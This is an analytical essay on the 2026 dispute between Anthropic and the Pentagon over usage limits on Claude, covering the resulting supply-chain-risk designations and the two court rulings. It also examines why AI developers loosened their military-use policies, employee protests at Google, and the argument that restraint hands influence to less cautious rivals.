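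Some people object to supplying armed forces at all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees asked their company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven toolkit, and wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. On this view, a supplier cannot control what an army does with a general-purpose tool, so it cannot enforce a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable military uses. The strike on the school in Minab supports this view because, by Amodei's own account, Claude could have helped to select that target without crossing either red line.

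The main argument against refusing all military work is that armies also protect people. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", and a company that refuses to supply any army can't supply these weapons. Google's departure also didn't stop the Maven programme. After Google let its contract lapse, Palantir carried on the work, and Maven later ran on Claude. An objector can accept all this and still refuse to take part, but the case then rests on avoiding complicity rather than preventing harm.

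### From the January talks to the designation

The talks began over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the tone stayed respectful. On 15 January Amodei explained that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", not from any wish to second-guess the Pentagon's operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

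Michael had little room to compromise, because Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January had required the any-lawful-use clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and gave the New York Times an interview in February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

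The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive, whom the government has not named, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software company that served the Pentagon. The government's evidence does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, or the legality or morality of using it. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for accepting "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential, and force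 Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day.

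Agencies complied at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, removed Claude from its AI platform, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security followed within days.

The Pentagon produced the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic a hostile company and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

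Amodei (2026) replied in conciliatory terms in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition and apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had described the protections in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes that companies must challenge in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. It applies to national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Lin in California. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the D.C. Circuit's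 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

The two laws define "supply chain risk" differently. Under § 3252, the threat must come from an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, plant unwanted functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Under § 4713, the threat can come from "any person", and the law uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". A court could therefore find that Anthropic met the second definition but not the first.

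Anthropic won an injunction in California on 26 March. Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation, and described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the Pentagon's AI supply during an active war. The designation stayed in force while they considered whether it was legal.

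### Judge Lin's ruling: retaliation for speech

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

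The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people. Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

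The government's best answer was that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This was a serious argument, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the government acted only when the company refused the clause. Lin replied that the same limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. That alone does not settle the matter, because a customer can learn something new about a supplier when the supplier rejects a term the customer now thinks is essential.

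Lin's other reply is harder to answer. The government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the danger, so Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot explain the designation.

Lin also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under § 3252, which targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then cited the risk of a "poisoned" update instead. This concern has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any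 other "black box" model.

The Pentagon also did not follow the required procedure. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the letters to Congress did not explain this. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

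Lin held that due process required the government to let Anthropic respond before it acted. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because Lin found its arguments too thin. It also lost some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

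### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: refusal of a contract term

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic was planning sabotage. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Lin had reviewed what seems to be the same episode and seen one unexplained remark, with no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use of Claude.

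The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company a fair chance to respond afterwards. Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March.

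Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Henderson read the statute narrowly, as a law about sabotage, data theft and similar manipulation. Henderson argued that the statute's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the words "or otherwise manipulate". On its own, "manipulate" could cover a developer that trains a model to refuse, but at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", it more naturally means something underhand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate what threats it had in mind.

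The majority's reading has some support in the text, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But it would cover many suppliers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions also fit the models the Pentagon bought instead. The main difference between those suppliers and Anthropic is that the Pentagon trusts them, and the majority's approach largely lets the Pentagon decide whom to trust.

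The two rulings are partly compatible, because Lin judged a government-wide ban and a boycott as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit judged only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But they conflict on motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the appeals court in California may consider the conflict next.

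On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the petition appears to have been published by early December 2026.

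### What the designation bars

"The blacklisting" was really four separate measures, and only the last is still in force.

| Measure | What it barred | After the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Any business with Anthropic by companies that work with the military | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
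| Designation under § 3252, 3 March | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Designation under § 4713, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor supplies it | Upheld on 25 September |

An aircraft manufacturer may therefore use Claude to design a passenger jet, but not in its work on a Pentagon contract. Amodei had described the § 3252 letter similarly in March, saying it covered only customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. Other federal agencies may buy Claude, but no one can require them to.

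Contractors have a harder time keeping the two kinds of work apart than the rule suggests. Trade associations told Lin that their members' government products already included work done with Anthropic's help, and that members had no clear guidance on what to do about it. A cautious company might drop Claude entirely, even though the law does not require it to.

On 17 April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin took the meeting as evidence that the officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

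### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's most certain loss is its two-year agreement of July 2025 with the Pentagon. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, though Anthropic probably lost less in payments than the agreement's $200 million ceiling.

The value of Anthropic's other federal business is harder to estimate. In August 2025 Anthropic had announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government, and several agencies outside defense were among those that cut the company off in February and March. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

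1789 Capital, an investment firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic lost capital rather than revenue, and a company can replace capital fairly easily if other investors want to fund it.

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing for relief has reason to give a high estimate, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month. The government argued that Anthropic's rising revenue in April and June showed the company had suffered little. Lin gave that evidence limited weight because the injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

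### Why a penalty differs from a lost sale

A supplier that refuses a customer's terms ordinarily loses the sale, and it can estimate that loss beforehand and decide whether the principle is worth it. Anthropic says it chose to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Instead, Notice & Comment observed, the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used act.

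When a buyer penalizes a refusal, it decides how much the refusal costs, and the amount need not be related to the contract's value. If "multiple billions" meant only two billion dollars, the forecast loss would still have been ten times the most the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic under the 2025 agreement. Most of that loss would have come from third parties, such as contractors afraid of losing their own Pentagon work. The label itself also does damage, because the government normally gives it to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

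The Pentagon can reply that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because Claude would still have reached its systems through other companies' products. This is the best reason for a measure that binds contractors, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Claude posed a risk whether the Pentagon or its contractors installed it. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors. In any case, the argument cannot justify telling a defense contractor to stop using Claude in its civilian business, or telling a housing regulator to stop using it at all.

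Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The lesson for other suppliers depends on which court is right about the government's motive. Refusing quietly might protect a supplier if the government acted because of Anthropic's publicity, as Lin found, but would not help if it acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, as the D.C. Circuit found. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Some companies may respond by accepting whatever the Pentagon asks. Others may stay out of defense work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

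The threat is worse for companies that depend on government work. Anthropic had enough commercial customers to keep its red lines through more than five months of litigation before it won a final judgment in one case. It then lost the other case. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon might have run out of money before any judge ruled.

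## Do developers loosen their limits when rivals do?

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave other developers a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, but most of them had begun relaxing their limits on military work long before, when nobody was threatening to punish a refusal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed theirs between January 2024 and February 2025. In about ten weeks of 2026, eight companies agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Both times, developers acted within a short time of each other, but there is little evidence that they were copying each other.

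### From Project Maven to the end of Google's pledge

In 2018 Google tightened its limits under pressure from its own staff. It had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April, and dozens resigned in May (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June, it promised not to use AI for weapons (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

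The pledge allowed military customers. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google ruled out weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging other uses, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom. Google therefore didn't obviously break its pledge when it accepted a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022, which The Next Web mentions in *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

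On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept the ban on weapons development. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists an update on that date.

OpenAI first explained that it wanted a clearer, more readable policy. It later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more convincing, because a company can make a policy readable without deleting a ban. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change, because Microsoft, a major defense contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. No frontier rival is known to have dropped a similar ban first, so OpenAI was probably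 not imitating one.

Anthropic made its first exceptions for government in June 2024, letting selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis (*Expanding access to Claude for government*). It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to governments' missions and legal powers. Its examples included early warning of military activity, which could leave time for diplomacy.

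On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's systems for secret data, which they said would help officials process large amounts of data and make better decisions quickly. By January 2026, Anthropic's military policy also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the federal court in California. Anthropic, the developer that refused the Pentagon, had thus loosened its limits a good deal in about a year and a half, apparently without an ultimatum.

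Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors in the same month as the Palantir announcement. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the decision by arguing that China and other competitors were racing to build open-source models, that one open standard would probably spread around the world, and that it should be American. The argument is about competition with Chinese developers, not with OpenAI or Anthropic. It also suits Meta, whose models would become the standard. In September 2025 the company extended the offer to allied countries, as announced in Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

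Google abandoned its weapons pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with three general principles and promised to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI (2024) had published nearly the same argument four months earlier in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*. Both companies wanted democracies to be guided by freedom and respect for human rights. The main difference was that OpenAI listed "fairness" where Google listed "equality".

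Google may have copied the sentence from OpenAI, but it is at least as likely that both companies drew on the same source. OpenAI published its statement on the day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and welcomed the memorandum in that statement. By then, companies that wanted government work had good reason to talk about democratic leadership.

### Ten weeks in 2026

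Hegseth's order of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), preceded all the 2026 agreements. It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

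xAI agreed first. A defense official confirmed that it had signed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published on 23 February. Until then Claude had been the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, and officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. The Pentagon was now hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted that both would have to accept "all lawful purposes". One source said that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

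Four days later, late on 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had already collapsed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Google amended its existing contract on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies, including all three of these developers.

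The terms did not loosen steadily from one contract to the next. xAI signed first and has no publicly known limits. OpenAI signed second and kept more control, including its safety stack. Google signed third and reportedly got weaker terms than OpenAI, even though OpenAI had already published clauses that Google could have asked for. Google's contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or unsupervised autonomous weapons, but it gives Google no veto.

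xAI's terms may also be stricter than they look. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Lewin said the Pentagon's contracts refer to certain existing laws and include agreed safety mechanisms. If so, OpenAI may differ from xAI mainly in having published its terms. Lewin was defending the government's side of a public quarrel, however, and xAI has published nothing that would confirm the account.

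The agreements of 1 May do not show whether terms got looser, because their limits are mostly secret. Unclassified work further complicates the comparison. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. One source thought this hardly mattered, since people would mostly use the models to make slides faster. OpenAI then insisted on keeping its safeguards for classified work. On this evidence, it insisted on more protection when the possible uses became more dangerous, rather than steadily loosening its limits.

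### Why the terms converged

Developers could loosen their limits at about the same time because they imitate each other, because one large buyer presses them all, or because they have come to share beliefs about national security. Internal records would be the best way to distinguish these causes. If developers were imitating rivals, their staff would have cited a rival's terms as a reason to drop a limit, even where no customer had asked for the change. If a buyer were pressing them, they would adopt its wording soon after it demanded the change and keep their limits wherever it did not insist. If a developer had changed its beliefs, it would loosen its limits before anyone demanded it and stand by the change even after losing the contract.

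No developer has released such records, but the public evidence for 2026 suggests that pressure came from the buyer more than from rivals. The Pentagon put "any lawful use" into an order more than six weeks before xAI's signing became public, and its officials told OpenAI and Google they would have to accept the same standard. OpenAI's talks had been slow, and they ended the week of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic.

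Rivals still made the Pentagon's pressure more effective. While Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, the Pentagon had no replacement for Anthropic. xAI's agreement gave it an alternative, which could weaken OpenAI's bargaining position even if OpenAI didn't copy xAI's terms. *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the Georgetown analyst Owen Daniels as saying that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because other developers had complied.

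The Pentagon also seems to have used its dispute with Anthropic in its other negotiations. Someone familiar with the talks told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the other three developers. It is harder for any one developer to refuse the Pentagon when the Pentagon has several suppliers, and Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said after Google's agreement that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority.

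Pressure from the buyer cannot fully explain developers' decisions, since Anthropic faced the most pressure and still refused. Beliefs probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI said it signed because the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" as potential adversaries adopt AI, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and American developers. But Amodei also believes the military needs AI, so a general belief in national defense does not determine which terms a company will accept.

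Pressure from the buyer is a weaker explanation for the earlier changes, since no known order in 2024 required OpenAI to delete its ban or Meta to offer Llama to the armed forces. Changed beliefs and the prospect of sales both fit better, but they are hard to separate because the companies gained customers by acting on what they said they believed. Meta's offer to allied governments, for example, fits both a conviction about democratic alliances and a plan to spread Llama.

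Imitation could also have played a part, since each company could see that the one before it had lost little by relaxing its limits. But none of them gave a rival American developer's conduct as its reason. Companies do sometimes cite competitors openly. When Anthropic weakened its safety framework in February 2026, its head of research, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". On military use, Google came closest to this when a spokesperson, asked about its April agreement, said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" and technology companies supporting national security. The other companies' involvement probably made Google's decision easier to defend, even if it did not cause it.

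The government has since made it harder for developers to restore their limits. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, including its rule that no supplier may be able to block the use of a system that missions depend on. The memorandum also covers subcontractors, and agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. It came after the main agreements, so it cannot have caused them. But a developer that now wanted stricter terms could risk its existing contracts as well as a new one.

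The same memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, which earlier directives from this administration did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A dominant buyer can therefore tighten limits for all its suppliers as well as loosen them, though this rule adds little where surveillance is already legal.

### Limits that developers kept or tightened

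Developers do not always match their most permissive rival. Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving, even though xAI was participating fully. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

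Google's decision to leave the contest is consistent with its principles. In 2018 and again in 2025 it distinguished general-purpose technology from custom work, and software for drone swarms is clearly custom work. Google gave up a possible prize to maintain this distinction. The distinction is easy to criticise, because an officer on a classified network might use a general-purpose model for much the same task. The Pentagon had not threatened to punish companies for leaving, so Google's exit also fits the idea that developers keep more of their limits when the buyer doesn't insist.

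OpenAI tightened its terms three days after signing the agreement, following public criticism. It added the ban on intentional domestic surveillance and the wording on purchased data. Anthropic's refusal may have helped, because it gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI. The Pentagon may also have been more flexible than usual because it had just cut off the supplier of the only frontier model in established use on its classified networks. One renegotiation is weak evidence that rivals generally push each other toward stricter limits, but it shows that terms can become stricter even when a more permissive supplier is available.

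OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. A company interested only in taking Anthropic's business had little reason to do either. But OpenAI may still have acted wholly or partly out of self-interest, because if its contract became the industry standard, no rival could win work by accepting weaker limits or win praise by demanding stronger ones. If the Pentagon had given everyone OpenAI's terms, developers could not have competed by dropping limits. Google's reported terms suggest that either the Pentagon did not offer everyone those terms or Google did not ask for them.

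OpenAI also opposed the supply chain risk designation, and said it had told the government so. OpenAI gave up little by doing this and protected itself from the same treatment, but its opposition is still some evidence against the view that rivals welcomed Anthropic's punishment. Google had a more direct interest in Anthropic's survival, because it was investing up to $40 billion in the company while supplying the Pentagon with a competing model.

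### What employees could change

Staff pressure succeeded at Google in 2018, and in February 2026 AI companies may still have feared similar revolts among their engineers, according to Axios. Google employees tried again on 27 April with a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The OECD's *Google Employees Protest AI Collaboration with U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) counted more than 560 signatures. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) later put the number above 600. The signers came from Google DeepMind, Google's cloud business and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

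Google staff asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, adding that the systems make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their main argument was that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks, because those networks are cut off from the public internet. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarised their objection as being that "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

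OpenAI's cleared staff and filters partly address the employees' concern, but that concern applies more strongly to the contract their own company signed, which reportedly lets the government have the filters adjusted.

According to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its contract the day the letter arrived and confirmed the agreement the next day. Managers had probably already decided, so the letter came too late to test how much influence the staff had. Google's only public responses were the spokesperson's remark about a consortium and its general statement against mass surveillance and unsupervised weapons, and neither addresses the argument that Google could not check.

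Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appeared limited. A comparison with the Maven campaign supports this. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, roughly seven times as many as signed the 2026 letter, and they had months to campaign before the contract ran out. They also asked Google to give up less, since the Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars. The 2026 letter asked Google to give up a whole category of government work, two months after the Pentagon had tried to cut its contractors off from Anthropic.

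Staff opinion probably made it harder for Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over commercial pressure, and Kahn reported speculation that some employees would resign if the company dropped its limits. Anthropic's managers therefore risked losing researchers if they accepted the terms, as well as customers if they refused. Google's managers had less reason to expect many resignations.

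## Does restraint hand influence to less cautious developers?

Google's managers could have told the employees who wrote to them in April 2026 that refusing classified work would only pass it to a less careful company. AI developers have long defended building frontier models in much the same way. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whichever developer abstains.
2. The developers at the front shape the norms, the government policy and the uses of the technology.
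3. A developer that holds back loses its place at the front.
4. Cautious developers should therefore take part, because otherwise less cautious ones will have that influence.

Sam Altman made a brief version of this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

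In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition to advanced AI lasting "centuries rather than years or decades", but that it had to prepare for the fast progress it expected. It argued that safety researchers need the most capable models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, Anthropic argued, because researchers have to develop a model themselves to study its internal workings or retrain it. It warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier".

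This argument is more about knowledge than influence. A safety method that Anthropic discovers and publishes can help even if no official listens to the company. But the argument supports working near the frontier, not necessarily leading it or selling the results. Anthropic at first acted on that distinction. It trained Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. A later Anthropic statement, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, is closer to the four steps. In it, Anthropic says that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than "cede that ground".

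### From building models to supplying armies

The same argument applies to military contracts with few changes. Armed forces will use AI no matter which company refuses to supply it, suppliers help decide how it is used, and a company that refuses loses that influence. OpenAI could defend its Pentagon agreement this way, since the agreement puts OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff on classified networks.

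Amodei defended ordinary military work on different grounds, citing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Anyone who believes that would supply the Pentagon even if no rival could. But for the two uses that Anthropic refused, the argument's four steps favour acceptance. If Claude does not analyse purchased data about Americans, Grok might, and xAI has no publicly known limits. Anthropic therefore relies on the argument when building frontier models, but sets it aside for these two uses when selling them to the military.

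This combination is defensible because step 2 assumes that taking part brings influence. A developer that builds a frontier model decides how to train, test and release it, but a supplier that accepts an any-lawful-use clause and has no working filters decides very little. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so if it had given up its two limits, it would have kept the contract but lost its only means of influencing how the Pentagon used its models.

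Amodei also seems to have had a reason unrelated to influence. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon replace it, which suggests that it mainly wanted to keep its own product out of the two uses rather than prevent them altogether. Amodei also mentioned that a sudden gap could disrupt operations, and this concern could explain the offer instead. *Core views* does not discuss military work, so it does not explain where the argument for taking part should stop in such cases.

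### What could the argument not justify?

Almost anyone can argue that their restraint would hand influence to someone less cautious. A company that sells spyware to a dictatorship can claim that a worse company would otherwise make the sale, and it may be right. AI developers can also use this argument against each other. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start an alternative to it. Both may have judged their rivals correctly, but each new company founded to be safer also added a competitor.

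The argument can also justify more and more over time. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. According to the post, Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. *Core views* describes holding Claude back but does not promise to keep doing so. Still, the complaint identifies a real weakness in the argument. If influence depends on position, first place is always better than second, so step 3 never gives a developer a reason to slow down.

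A supporter can reply that people misuse many good arguments, and that this one needs a limit the developer sets before a tempting offer arrives. Anthropic set one in *Core views*, where it said it would "sound the alarm" and try to prevent the development of dangerous systems if the evidence showed that nobody could make advanced AI safe. This limit is vague, and Anthropic admitted that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Its two military red lines were much clearer, and it kept them when they became expensive. That is good evidence that Anthropic will refuse some sales, but weaker evidence that it would stop building a model.

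### Does taking part speed up the race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes step 1. Grace argues that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, even though people often treat technology as inevitable. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have largely avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

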